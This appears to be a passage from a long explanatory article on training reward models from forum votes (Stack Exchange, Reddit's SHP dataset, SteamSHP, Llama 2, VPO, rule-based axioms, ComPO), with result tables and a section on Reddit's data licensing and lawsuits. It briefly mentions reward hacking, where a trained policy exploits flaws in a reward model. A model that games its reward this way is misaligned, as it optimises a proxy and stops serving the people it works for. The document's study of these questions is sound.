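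| Source of votes | Agreement with Chatbot Arena users (%) | RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 84.4 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 83.3 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 69.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 77.0 |

Guessing would score 50 on the Arena test, where people chose between two chatbots' replies. A model trained on Reddit votes scored barely above that, while one trained on Stack Exchange votes beat ArmoRM, an existing open reward model that scored 60.2. Surprisingly, training on mathematics votes alone worked as well as training on votes from all subjects, which suggests that the model was learning something broader than the subject matter.

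Wang and colleagues also tried cleaning the vote data by discarding every pair that one of Qwen's existing reward models ranked differently from the voters. This raised the RewardBench score from 69.0 to 85.4 on Quora data. It barely changed the score on Stack Exchange data (84.4 to 84.9), which they attribute to that site's stricter moderation. The Quora result is somewhat weak evidence that votes save annotation, because the developer needs a good reward model before starting.

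The size of the vote gap made little difference on Stack Exchange either. A model trained on pairs separated by 1 or 2 votes matched Arena users' preferences 63.1 per cent of the time, against 62.5 per cent for pairs separated by 11 or more. The narrow pairs did worse on RewardBench, at 79.9 against 85.2, but better on RM-Bench. Discarding pairs with close vote counts, as Gao and colleagues did on Reddit, may be unnecessary on a site where people vote more carefully.

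### Why "good" and "bad" worked better than a ranking

Vote scores provide a ranking, and Askell and colleagues had found earlier in the same paper that preference modelling works best on ranked data. They expected rankings to work best for pre-training too, but a cruder form transferred better.

They called the cruder form binarisation. Suppose answer A beat answer B. The usual method trains the reward model to score A above B. Binarisation turns this into two separate comparisons, each between two copies of the same text with different tags:

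- A tagged "good" should score higher than A tagged "bad".
- B tagged "bad" should score higher than B tagged "good".

Accuracy was on average about 5 percentage points higher with the binarised data than with the ranked data after 500 fine-tuning pairs, and about 2 points higher after 5,000.

Their explanation is that a ranking from one source can be wrong for another. Stack Exchange voters might rank a terse expert answer above a patient explanation, while annotators with guidelines about helpfulness might do the reverse. A model that has learned the forum's ranking then has to unlearn it. The tags avoid this because both scores in a binarised pair belong to the same text, so any general score for that text cancels out of the loss. The model has to learn which features go with "good" and which with "bad", but it doesn't have to rank one text above another.

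Askell and colleagues tested this explanation on an artificial task. They made 676 symbols, one for each ordered pair of capital letters, such as AC and PQ, and ranked them at random. Each text was one symbol repeated several times. They then pre-trained models on versions of the ranking scrambled by 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps, and fine-tuned them on the correct ranking. Another model learned only that symbols in the top half were good and those in the bottom half were bad.

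The model needed more fine-tuning data as the ranking became more scrambled, and past some point pre-training was worse than no pre-training. The model with good and bad tags did about as well as the one with 40 swaps. It therefore did worse than models given a ranking close to the right one and better than those given a badly wrong one. Forty swaps move at most 80 of the 676 symbols, so the tags were the better choice unless the two rankings were already quite similar.

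The experiment fits the explanation, but it is very artificial. Its symbols have no content, so a model can only memorise where each one belongs. Real answers share features such as clarity and correctness, and forum voters and annotators could agree on most of those features while disagreeing about particular answers. It's hard to know how many swaps separate Stack Exchange voters' rankings from those of paid annotators.

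### The added language-modelling loss

Pre-training on the preference loss alone turned out to be a bad idea. In the tests on Reddit data, it helped when there were very few fine-tuning examples, but with more of them the model ended up worse than one that had skipped the public stage. The fix was to train the model on two things at once:

$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + L_{\text{language, better text}}$$

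The second term is the ordinary loss for predicting text, applied to the better text in each pair. The check for extra reading showed that this term did little by itself. Together, the two losses consistently improved sample efficiency. Askell and colleagues saw the same pattern on their other datasets.

The researchers suspected that a model trained only on the preference loss learns trivial features, such as text length or the frequency of certain words, because these are an easy way to predict votes. Predicting the text as well would force the model to keep track of the language. It might also just stop the model from forgetting what it learned in the first stage, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

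Later evidence supports the point about length. Wang and colleagues divided their Stack Exchange test pairs by whether voters had preferred the longer or the shorter answer. Very early in training, the model was right on 82 per cent of pairs where the longer answer had won and 57 per cent where the shorter one had. With more training pairs, the first figure stayed roughly level while the second slowly rose, as the model learned to handle cases where length was misleading.

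Developers may no longer need Anthropic's two adjustments. Wang and colleagues say they follow the binary approach, but the loss they give is the normal pairwise one, without tags or a language-modelling term, and their models transferred well. However, they had nearly three times as many Stack Exchange pairs as Anthropic and started with much better language models, and they did not test whether the adjustments still help.

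### Anthropic's 2022 assistant

Anthropic used the method again in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The company pre-trained its reward models on the same public data, fine-tuned them on annotated conversations, and then used them to train a chat assistant.

Anthropic still collected a lot of annotation. Crowdworkers talked to the models and chose between two replies at each turn, which produced 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm in the main dataset. A later round with updated models added another 22,000. The main dataset alone is 28 times as large as the 5,000-pair sets on which the benefit of public data was already fading. If the 2021 curves apply here, votes could have replaced only a small part of the annotation Anthropic bought.

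There are other reasons to keep paying for annotation. The crowdworkers judged the assistant's own replies in conversation, and many deliberately tried to provoke harmful ones. Stack Exchange has little comparable data. But the crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63 per cent of the time. Bai and colleagues had mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

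### A larger test with more annotation

Wang and colleagues made a comparison that the 2021 experiment was too small to support. They fine-tuned reward models on three preference datasets of very different sizes, starting from either an ordinary language model or one already trained on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. The table gives the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy without and then with the vote data, corrected for length and formatting.

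| Test | HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena users' choices | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Correct mathematics | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Correct code | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Harmlessness | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

The gains on mathematics and code are large but mostly shrink as the fine-tuning set grows, as Anthropic's gains did. Votes added less than 2 points on Arena users' choices and slightly lowered scores on harmlessness in two of the three cases. The paper's headline gains of over 10 per cent are relative, so the 14 per cent gain on code with HelpSteer2, for instance, is 8.5 points.

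Comparing scores across datasets doesn't show how much annotation the votes saved. With votes, a model trained on 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs scored 66.7 on the Arena test, while one trained without votes on 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, about fourteen times as many, scored 65.1. But HelpSteer2 without votes had already scored 64.8, almost the same as UltraFeedback. The datasets also differ in quality and subject, and UltraFeedback's labels came from a language model. A proper estimate would require training on increasing portions of one dataset.

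The votes may also not help where developers need help. More Stack Exchange data kept improving the large model on factual and technical tests, but not on tests of human taste. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to judges who like long, heavily formatted answers. However, style hardly affected HelpSteer2's trained annotators, and more votes didn't improve the model's predictions of their choices either. The researchers leave this question open.

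Votes save the most annotation in mathematics and programming, where annotation is also easiest to avoid. In these areas a developer can often give a reward without a reward model, by checking the answer or running the code. Wang and colleagues note that such checks are possible, and say that reward models are now most needed for subjective qualities, where better annotation matters more than more pre-training data.

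Their results from training a policy are more favourable. They used two 72-billion-parameter reward models, one trained with the vote stage and one without, to train a 32-billion-parameter language model. The vote stage raised its score by 7.9 points on code and by 4.6 points on creative writing, which can't be checked with a rule. These were Alibaba's own tests and probably used a language model to judge the answers, so the writing result needs confirmation elsewhere. It is still the best sign in this work that Stack Exchange votes can help with more than technical answers.

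### Cheaper labels from language models

In 2021, a developer who couldn't afford more annotation had few options besides public data. Now the developer can ask a language model which of two responses is better. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, for example, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million after checking them, mostly by machine.

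Annotators first verified a small set of pairs under a strict protocol, using search engines to check facts and language models to help run code. Language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-labelled examples as a guide. The researchers trained a reward model on the machine labels, tested it on the human ones, and looked for more pairs to label of the kinds it got wrong. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs. For the remaining tens of millions, they used reward models and language models, with no further human work.

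One of the resulting reward models, with 8 billion parameters, matched Arena users' preferences 70.6 per cent of the time and scored 93.7 on RewardBench. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on Stack Exchange votes alone scored 62.8 and 84.4. These results come from separate papers, but the comparison is reasonable because both groups also tested ArmoRM and got nearly the same scores for it on these two benchmarks. Part of the gap probably comes from newer base models and more data, but the smallest Skywork model, with 0.6 billion parameters, also beat the 7-billion-parameter model on both tests. The 72-billion-parameter model trained on 15 million vote pairs and 800,000 further preference pairs reached only 68.3 on the Arena test, without the correction for style.

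Labeling by language models is now a strong alternative to votes for saving money on a general reward model. The models can label data on almost any subject and follow written guidelines, which forum voters never saw. Human annotation is still part of the process, and Liu and colleagues report that their results depended on it, but each human label now guides many machine labels.

Votes still have two advantages. The first is that they need no further labelling, whereas Liu and colleagues considered it too expensive to relabel their whole collection even by machine, and left many pairs unchanged if their reward model was already confident about them. The second is that votes come from people. Wang and colleagues warn that a developer who filters human choices through an existing reward model may copy that model's judgements, and labels written by a language model carry the same risk. But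 human votes help only if they add something, and 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange votes added little on the subjective tests, where a human opinion would be most useful.

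## The Stanford Human Preferences dataset

Anthropic did not release the Reddit pairs it used in 2021, so anyone else who wanted to train on Reddit votes needed another source. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues at Stanford built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) using techniques from a 2022 paper by Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta. SHP contains 385,563 preference pairs from 18 subreddits. Each pair consists of two human-written direct replies to the same post.

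### From threads to pairs

The team chose subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers where people ask questions and value helpful answers. They also wanted answers with some objective basis, so r/askscience qualified and r/AskAmericans did not. The subjects include law, physics, philosophy and car repair, but the number of pairs per subreddit varies widely, from 3,041 for r/asksocialscience to 62,888 for r/askengineers. Together, r/askculinary and r/askbaking account for a quarter of the dataset.

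Reddit makes it hard to get more than the top 1,000 posts of a subreddit, so the team started with those and used Reddit's search function to find 25 similar posts for each one. This gave them up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. They kept only unedited text posts from before 2023 with a score of at least 10. Each comment needed a score of at least 2, meaning at least one more upvote than downvotes, because Reddit starts every comment at 1. They dropped comments by moderators, deleted users and the person who had asked the question, and took at most 50 comments from any post so that a few huge threads would not dominate the data.

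Because comments must meet a score threshold, even the lower-scoring comment in a pair had some support from readers. SHP therefore gives a reward model hardly any examples of the spam, abuse or nonsense that readers vote down.

### The timestamp rule

To offset the head start of early comments, the Stanford team kept a pair only if the higher-scoring comment had not been visible for longer than the other one. (One line of their selection criteria gives the order the wrong way round, but their explanation and the data itself follow this rule.)

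In the invented thread, C scores higher than both A and B despite being posted later, so both pairs enter the dataset. A scores higher than B, but A was posted ninety minutes earlier, so the team would discard that pair.

The rule removes the advantage of a head start, but not the effects of herding. Stanford warns that SHP's labels may differ from what people would choose if they voted without seeing the scores. The rule also can't show how many people read each comment, and it doesn't correct for readers' tastes, so a joke that outscores an earlier serious answer still counts as the better response.

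The rule also makes the preferred comment in an SHP pair always the later one, except when the two have the same timestamp. A model that could work out the order of posting from the text would label almost the whole dataset correctly without judging quality. Late comments could easily differ from early ones, since their writers have had longer to write and can correct or add to what others have said, and a reward model might learn to favour these features. If the best answer is posted first, it can never be preferred to a later comment. DialogRPT's one-hour window avoids this, because either comment in a pair can be the preferred one.

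### SteamSHP

To test the dataset, Stanford NLP trained two reward models, SteamSHP-Large (780 million parameters) and SteamSHP-XL (3 billion). Both started from FLAN-T5, an open family of language models from Google. Each model takes a post and two replies as input and outputs "A" or "B" to indicate the preferred reply. To score a single reply, a developer enters it as A, leaves B empty and uses the probability of the answer "A". Scoring replies separately lowers accuracy by about half a percentage point.

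The team used only 125,000 of the 392,000 available training examples. They left out examples that were too long for the models, took at most five pairs from each post, and kept only SHP pairs in which one comment had at least twice the score of the other. In the invented thread, C over B passes the score filter with a ratio of 4.4, while C over A fails with 1.7.

Filtering discards many labels, but in a test on r/askculinary it improved the model's accuracy on test pairs with a score ratio below 3.5, and the team found no real downside on the others. Close scores on Reddit are probably weak evidence of which comment is better, so training on them mostly adds noise. On Stack Exchange, by contrast, Wang and colleagues found that the size of the vote gap hardly mattered for agreement with Arena users. The ratio is also a crude filter, since it accepts a pair with scores of 4 and 2, a difference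 of two votes, but rejects one with scores of 500 and 300.

SteamSHP was trained on guided annotation as well as votes. About 43,000 of the available examples were annotated helpfulness pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The team thinned out the Reddit pairs but not these, so the annotated pairs may have made up as much as a third of the training data.

| Test pairs | SteamSHP-Large (%) | SteamSHP-XL (%) |
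|---|---|---|
| All | 72.0 | 72.8 |
| r/legaladvice | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| r/askphysics | 78.9 | 80.0 |
| r/asksocialscience | 82.3 | 73.1 |
| r/askhistorians | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| r/changemyview | 69.8 | 70.4 |
| r/askphilosophy | 68.4 | 69.1 |
| r/askbaking | 66.6 | 67.4 |
| Anthropic helpfulness (annotated) | 73.1 | 73.1 |

The larger model has about four times as many parameters but gains less than one point overall, so the labels may limit accuracy more than the model does. The big drop on r/asksocialscience is a difference of at most 17 correct answers between the two models, since that subreddit has only 188 test pairs. Accuracy is lowest on r/askbaking, which is evidence against the idea that votes are easier to predict where questions have definite answers, as in law and physics.

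These models also depend heavily on the communities in their training data. A model trained on cooking votes, for example, will do poorly on questions about cars, so Stanford advises developers to train and test on related subreddits. This dependence is a serious limitation for a general chatbot, although some developers adjust for the subreddit during training.

The researchers intended SHP's labels to show which response is more helpful, and they advise against using the dataset to reduce harm. They warn that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one, since most comments cite no sources, though r/askhistorians has strict moderators who expect citations. Reddit's users are also disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. A larger successor, *SHP-2*, extends the collection to 4.8 million pairs in 129 subject areas and adds Stack Exchange,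 but a higher score still doesn't guarantee that an answer is true.

### Llama 2 and a test against annotators

Meta used SHP in 2023 for the reward models of Llama 2, a family of open language models. The company had collected about 2.9 million comparisons for the reward models. Its own annotators supplied 1.42 million, Stack Exchange 1.04 million (about 36 per cent) and SHP 74,882 (less than 3 per cent).

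Those are shares of the data Meta collected, but Meta trained its reward models on different mixtures. It trained the helpfulness model on all of its own helpfulness pairs, plus samples of its safety pairs and of the outside data. Helpfulness data of every kind made up only 10 per cent of the safety model's mixture, so votes can have contributed little to it.

Meta first used the outside data to start training its reward models while it was still collecting its own annotations. It then kept the data because it saw no sign of harm. It also suggested, without measurements, that more varied data could help the reward models generalise and make reward hacking harder. The votes supplemented more than a million comparisons that Meta paid for.

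Meta also ran SteamSHP-XL on pairs that its own annotators had labelled under written guidelines. This tests fairly directly whether a model trained largely on votes makes the same choices as guided annotators. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with the labels. Guessing would score 50.

| Judge | Meta helpfulness | Meta safety | Anthropic harmlessness | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
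| SteamSHP-XL | 52.8 | 43.8 | 34.2 | 75.7 |
| Open Assistant reward model | 53.8 | 53.4 | 68.4 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4, without special training | 58.6 | 58.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Meta's helpfulness reward model | 63.2 | 62.8 | 71.0 | 80.0 |

SteamSHP-XL predicted Reddit votes well and Meta's helpfulness labels barely better than chance. It did worse than chance on safety, and in Anthropic's harmlessness pairs it chose the reply that annotators considered more harmful about twice as often as the other one. Random errors would have left its accuracy near 50 per cent, so the bias is systematic, probably towards replies that give people what they asked for. Stanford had warned against using SHP to judge safety. However, Anthropic's helpfulness pairs could have taught the model the same bias, so votes may not be the only cause.

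The helpfulness result is harder to interpret because Meta's test was difficult for every judge. Annotators compared two replies from versions of the same model, and many of the replies were similar. Meta's helpfulness model, which was trained on data from the same annotation programme, agreed with the annotators only 63.2 per cent of the time overall. Agreement was 80.7 per cent when they considered one reply significantly better, but only 54.7 per cent when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. SteamSHP-XL's score was about a fifth of the way from chance to the Meta model's overall score.

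SteamSHP-XL had other disadvantages. Stanford trained it on examples of no more than 500 tokens, mostly a single question and answer, while Meta's examples averaged about 800 tokens over nearly four turns. Length may explain part of its poor score. On Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, it was right 73.1 per cent of the time in Stanford's test, which left out long examples, but 66.8 per cent in Meta's. It was also much smaller than Meta's largest models, and it was trained mainly on text written by people, whereas Meta's annotators judged machine-generated text.

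The Open Assistant model scored 55.0 on SHP, which suggests that it had learned little about Reddit votes, yet it did about as badly as SteamSHP-XL on Meta's helpfulness pairs. Poor transfer to Meta's annotators was therefore not unique to vote data. Meta's test shows that SteamSHP-XL could not replace those annotators, but not how much of the failure came from the votes.

Wang and colleagues later trained a newer model on Reddit votes, and it too predicted Arena users' choices little better than chance. Training on Stack Exchange votes gave clearly better results. This suggests that the earlier model's age and small size don't fully explain its poor performance, and that Reddit votes are part of the problem, at least for judging chatbots.

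### Weighting pairs by their votes

Stanford's ratio filter discards pairs with close votes, whereas vote-based preference optimisation (VPO), introduced by Cho and colleagues, keeps them but trains the model towards a weaker preference. If the first response has $v_1$ votes and the second has $v_2$, VPO's target probability for the first is $(v_1 + c)/(v_1 + v_2 + 2c)$. This is an estimate of $\theta$, the unknown share of people who would prefer the first response. VPO starts with a $\text{Beta}(c,\; c)$ distribution for $\theta$, which favours neither response. The votes update this to $\text{Beta}(v_1 + c,\; v_2 + c)$, whose mean is the target. In effect, the method adds $c$ imaginary votes to each response.

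One SHP thread shows why this could help. A baker who had halved the sugar in a cheesecake asked why recipes use so much. The top comment, with 101 points, explained how sugar balances the rich ingredients. In three others, with 15, 14 and 9 points, people mostly said they also used less sugar or found recipes too sweet. Plain DPO treats 15 points against 14 as being as clear a win as 101 against 9. With $c = 1$, VPO sets targets of 0.52 and 0.91 for these pairs, so the model learns mainly that the explanation was better than the anecdotes.

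The method has less to say about how much evidence lies behind a preference. Take two pairs with the same ratio of votes but very different totals:

| Votes | Target probability | Reward gap the model aims for | Chance that most people prefer the first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 against 4 | 0.545 | 0.18 | 62% |
| 500 against 400 | 0.555 | 0.22 | over 99.9% |

The last column follows from the Beta distribution if each vote is an independent choice between the two responses. It is still unclear which response is more popular after nine votes, but there is almost no doubt after 900. VPO gives the two pairs nearly the same target because it uses only the mean of the distribution. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict how divided people are, since a 500 to 400 split is still close. But a developer who wants better-supported pairs to count for more would have to give them extra weight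 separately. The certainty in the table is exaggerated for real Reddit votes because of herding.

VPO clearly did better than plain DPO with LLaMA 7B, but much of its apparent improvement over the starting model came from longer answers. The starting model had already been trained on SHP text and other conversations. On general prompts, VPO's win rate against it fell from 55 to 49.6 per cent after a correction for length, and plain DPO's fell to 24.2 per cent. Cho and colleagues tried nine methods and settings on LLaMA, and none won more than half of the length-corrected comparisons. Weighting the votes prevented most of the damage that DPO did, but this test gives little evidence that preference training on Reddit votes improved the model.

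In SHP, preferred comments with a large lead in votes are longer on average than those with a small lead (529 versus 462). Because VPO learns more from the large leads, its models could be expected to write longer answers than models trained with the unweighted methods, and they did.

Results for the smaller Pythia 2.8B model are less reliable. Cho and colleagues tried five values of $c$ on the general prompts from their main results. The win rate was 57.1 per cent with $c$ at 1, but 49.1 per cent with $c$ at 0.3. Lowering $c$ from 1 to 0.3 barely changes the training targets. For 5 votes against 4, the target moves from 0.545 to 0.552, and for 101 against 9, it moves from 0.911 to 0.916. Such small changes seem unlikely to lower the win rate by eight points, so ordinary variation between training runs may explain some of the drop.

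Weighting also can't correct for votes that reward the wrong qualities. Cho and colleagues noticed that one unweighted method, identity preference optimisation, often produced answers that were engaging but unclear, and they suspected this came from Reddit users' taste for such comments. VPO gives these comments less influence when they win narrowly, but it still trains the model to strongly prefer those that win by a wide margin.

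### Access and cost

When Stanford built SHP, collecting Reddit votes cost almost nothing. The team scraped the site under its public terms for developers, without a separate agreement with Reddit, and the Pushshift project regularly published copies of the whole site. Later in 2023, Reddit restricted this bulk access and began charging for heavy use of its API.

Reddit now sells AI companies access to its content. Google signed a licence in 2024 to train its models on it, according to Realtid's *Reddit har varit kung på internet i årtionden* (2026). According to Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google’s (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal*, the licence is worth roughly $60 million a year, and Reddit may be willing to give it up because Google's AI answers keep readers off the site. At Lambert's estimate of $500,000 for a smaller annotation contract, the same money would pay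 for 120 contracts a year. The comparison is a little unfair because a licensee also gets an enormous amount of text, but for a developer who mainly wants preference labels, Reddit is no longer an obviously cheap source.

Reddit has also sued companies that took its content without a licence. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic for allegedly scraping the site to train Claude, relying on its user agreement and other state-law claims instead of copyright. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that these were really copyright claims. A federal judge disagreed in March 2026 and sent the case back to a California state court, according to Mondaq's *Northern District Of California Court Holds State Tort And Contract Claims Not* (2026). In September, a judge allowed the contract, contract interference and unfair competition claims to proceed, according to National Law Review's *Terms of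 Service Just Got Teeth* (2026). Anthropic partly succeeded against two other claims, which Reddit may amend. The ruling does not decide whether Anthropic is liable.

In a separate case in New York, Reddit accuses the AI search company Perplexity and the scraping company SerpApi of bypassing its technical protections. A federal judge let those claims go forward in the summer of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *RDDT Stock Set For Worst Day On Record* (2026). In late October, the judge was still considering whether Perplexity could keep its law firm, which had previously worked for Reddit (Koenig, *Proskauer, Reddit Attys Called To Testify In Data-Scraping Suit*, 2026).

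Ownership is also in dispute. A scraping company that Reddit has accused of taking its data argues that the content belongs to Reddit's users and that Reddit unfairly restricts access to it (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Data-Scraping Co. Says Reddit Must Face Counterclaims*). The Stanford team had noted that users keep ownership of their posts under Reddit's terms. Even so, the September ruling suggests that a platform's user agreement can support a claim against a scraper.

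New Reddit votes may soon become harder to collect even for people who only browse the site. Infostart's *Újragondolja működését a Reddit az AI miatt* (2026) reports that Reddit plans to move towards requiring visitors to log in, partly because AI companies collect its data. Reddit planned the first tests for the last quarter of 2026 in selected countries outside the United States, and has not yet decided how much visitors without an account will be able to read.

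## Three ways to correct votes before training

Filtering votes by time or score, or weighting them by vote count, can only use information the votes already contain. A vote score doesn't show whether an answer is true, which community liked it, or whether its supporters all share the same political views. Some researchers therefore kept the votes and added information from elsewhere. One group wrote rules that produce extra preference pairs, and another told the model which subreddit each vote came from. The social network X records who gave each rating to its fact-checking notes, so it can favour notes that people with opposing views both find helpful.

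### Extra pairs from written rules

As DialogRPT showed, a reward model trained on forum votes learns little about whether an answer is relevant or how to judge machine-written text. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tried to fill these gaps with six rules they call axioms. Each axiom describes a quality that people want in a long answer and gives a method for making pairs of answers in which one should have more of that quality.

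Take an invented question, "Why are my tomato leaves turning yellow?"

| Axiom | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Usefulness | An answer with 40 up-votes | Another answer, with 10 up-votes |
| 1. Relevance | Any answer to the question | An answer to "Why are my tomato leaves curling?" |
| 2. Groundedness | ChatGPT's answer, written with web pages about yellow leaves to hand | ChatGPT's answer from memory |
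| 3. Truthfulness | ChatGPT's answer that the plant lacks nitrogen | The same answer, changed to blame too much nitrogen |
| 4. Relevant grounding | An answer based on pages about yellow leaves | An answer based only on pages about storing tomatoes |
| 5. Thoroughness | ChatGPT's combination of the two top-voted answers, one about nitrogen and one about watering | An answer with fewer up-votes than either |

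Axiom 0 supplies the base pairs, from 905,000 Stack Exchange questions with about 3.4 answers each. Rosset and colleagues didn't use the Bradley–Terry loss for them. They asked the model to separate the two scores by a margin $\lambda$ that grows with the ratio of the votes:

$$\text{loss} = \max(0,\ \lambda - (r_{good} - r_{bad})), \qquad \lambda = \log_{10}\frac{v_{good}}{v_{bad}}$$

The margin is 0.60 for 40 votes against 10. Once the scores are that far apart, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect. In the invented thread from the first section, C's score has to exceed A's by 0.22 and B's by 0.65, so the model also learns from the size of the vote lead. Machine-written answers have no votes, so the researchers gave their pairs a fixed margin of 0.25.

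It was often hard to get ChatGPT to give false information, so the researchers created the false answers for axiom 3 by having it break a good answer into separate claims, alter each claim, and join them up again. Axiom 5 relies on the observation that Stack Exchange voters seldom push two answers with the same content to the top. A combination of the top two should therefore cover more than either does alone.

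### Why the wrong answers should be popular ones

For axiom 1, Rosset and colleagues found ten related questions for each question, which gave them about 40 wrong answers. They sampled from these answers with probability proportional to up-votes.

Suppose a related question has a detailed answer with links and 90 up-votes, and a one-line answer with 10. An even draw would pick the one-line answer as the wrong answer half the time, so the model could do fairly well by learning that long answers with links are correct, without considering the question. The weighted draw picks the detailed answer nine times in ten, while the right answer can be any answer to the question, including a short and unpopular one. Length and polish no longer indicate which answer is right, so the model has to compare the answer with the question.

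This removes the shortcut only from the relevance pairs. If Stack Exchange voters like long answers, the model can still learn that preference from axiom 0.

### Checking the rules with annotators

Rosset and colleagues then checked the rules by having annotators compare samples of the pairs under written definitions of the qualities. The researchers dropped any kind of pair in which annotators chose the supposedly better answer less than 70 per cent of the time. Annotators checked about 5,500 pairs in total. This method needs little annotation because one approved rule can produce hundreds of thousands of pairs.

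Some rules passed easily. Annotators preferred the answer with relevant passages to the one with irrelevant passages 89 per cent of the time, and the combined answer to the top-voted human answer 80 per cent of the time. But they preferred ChatGPT's answer with web pages to its answer from memory only 57 per cent of the time, so that comparison should have failed. ChatGPT could probably answer most of these questions without the web pages. Other groundedness comparisons passed, such as a ChatGPT answer with web pages against a low-voted human answer.

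The annotators weren't very good at spotting falsehoods. They chose the top-voted human answer over a deliberately false one only 61 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for GPT-4. They even preferred an answer to a different question in about a quarter of cases. For truthfulness, a constructed pair may therefore give a better label than voters or annotators do, since the developer knows which answer contains the false claims.

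### What the extra pairs changed

The researchers trained a small reward model, with 220 million parameters, on the up-vote pairs alone and then on larger and larger sets of axioms. They tested whether the model could rank the top-voted Stack Exchange answer above the other answers to the same question and about 40 answers to related questions. The model earned 100 points for ranking that answer first, 50 for second, 33 for third, and so on.

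They also tested the model on pairs of machine-written answers to 500 difficult research questions, such as how trees contribute to a healthy environment. At least three annotators judged each pair, and the researchers measured how often the model's choice matched the majority's, where guessing would match 50% of the time.

| Training pairs | Ranking score | Agreement with annotators (%) |
|---|---|---|
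| Up-votes only | 31.2 | 38.3 |
| + relevance | 64.3 | 34.2 |
| + groundedness | 65.5 | 56.5 |
| + truthfulness | 65.3 | not reported |
| + relevant grounding | 65.8 | 65.9 |
| + thoroughness | 64.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 45.5 | 65.4 |

The up-vote model agreed with annotators much less often than chance, which suggests a systematic bias. Reversing all its choices would have produced about 62 per cent agreement. When comparing answers from GPT-4 and the older ChatGPT, for example, the annotators preferred GPT-4 94 per cent of the time, and the up-vote model agreed with them 28 per cent of the time. Rosset and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in style between human and machine writing, noise in the votes, and the shortage of irrelevant answers on Stack Exchange.

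Adding relevance doubled the ranking score but slightly lowered agreement with annotators. The drop isn't surprising, because the relevance pairs contain only human writing, while the annotators judged only machine writing. Adding groundedness, the first axiom to include machine-written answers, greatly improved agreement. The human-likeness model helped DialogRPT in a similar way.

With all six axioms, the small model narrowly beat the 2023 version of GPT-4. However, GPT-4 called a tie in 8.9 per cent of cases, which the small model can't do. If those ties were scored as errors, counting half of them as correct instead would put GPT-4 ahead, at about 70 per cent.

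The evidence from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web, is weaker. On 17,622 annotated pairs of its answers, the extra axioms raised the model's accuracy from 51.1 to 58.1 per cent, but always choosing the longer answer would have been right 56.7 per cent of the time.

The axioms may also have replaced a bias against machine writing with one in favour of it. In every axiom 5 pair, ChatGPT wrote the better answer and a person wrote the worse one. After training on these pairs, a 7-billion-parameter version preferred the combined answer to the top-voted human answer 99 per cent of the time, far more often than the annotators did. When GPT-4 set the margins for the machine-written pairs, the figure fell to 59 per cent. Rosset and colleagues accept that even large reward models can overfit to the style and length of machine-written answers.

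It isn't clear that a larger model needs the axioms, either. Wang and colleagues' larger model, trained on Stack Exchange votes alone, predicted Arena users' choices clearly better than chance. The two tests used different questions and judges, but the result makes it unlikely that up-votes always teach a model to rank machine-written answers in the wrong order. Neither study compared a large model with and without the axioms.

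The axioms add comparisons that voters never made without correcting the existing ones, so the axiom 0 pairs still reflect herding, early posting and the tastes of frequent voters. Rosset and colleagues also didn't train a policy with their reward model, so they didn't find out whether a policy could exploit it.

### Telling the model who voted

The axioms describe qualities that nearly everyone wants, but communities disagree about what else makes a good answer. r/AskHistorians expects detailed answers with sources, while r/History takes similar questions and doesn't insist on them. A developer who pools votes from both will train the model on conflicting preferences.

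Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *COMPO*, dealt with this by putting the subreddit's name in front of the question. The reward model's loss becomes

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(f(s, x, y_{good}) - f(s, x, y_{bad})\big)$$

where $f$ is the reward, $s$ is the name, $x$ is the question and the two $y$ terms are the comments. It is the Bradley–Terry loss from the first section with one more input.

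Suppose that 80 per cent of votes in one subreddit favour a long answer with sources, 80 per cent in another favour a short one, and both supply equally many pairs. If the model isn't given the subreddit names, the disagreement looks like random noise, and the model can do no better than give both answers the same reward, for an average loss of 0.69. With the names, it can score the long answer 1.39 higher than the short one in the first subreddit and 1.39 lower in the second, which reduces the average loss to 0.50.

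Kumar and colleagues built a dataset for this purpose, ComPRed, with about 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits. They used Stanford's timestamp rule, and the score ratio and limit on pairs per post from SteamSHP's training. They also discarded pairs in which one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other. Unlike the Stanford team, they looked for subreddits that discuss similar topics but differ in values or norms, such as r/personalfinance, which serves people on middle incomes, and a community for people who want to retire early.

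| Group of subreddits | Reward accuracy without name (%) | Reward accuracy with name (%) | Wins for ComPO over plain DPO (%) | Wins with a random wrong name over the right one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1 | 66.2 | 55.6 | 44.2 |
| Finance | 65.7 | 66.0 | 56.7 | 47.8 |
| History | 64.1 | 65.2 | 62.3 | 43.8 |
| Politics | 63.4 | 64.2 | 59.7 | 41.2 |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3 | 64.5 | 55.0 | 46.1 |

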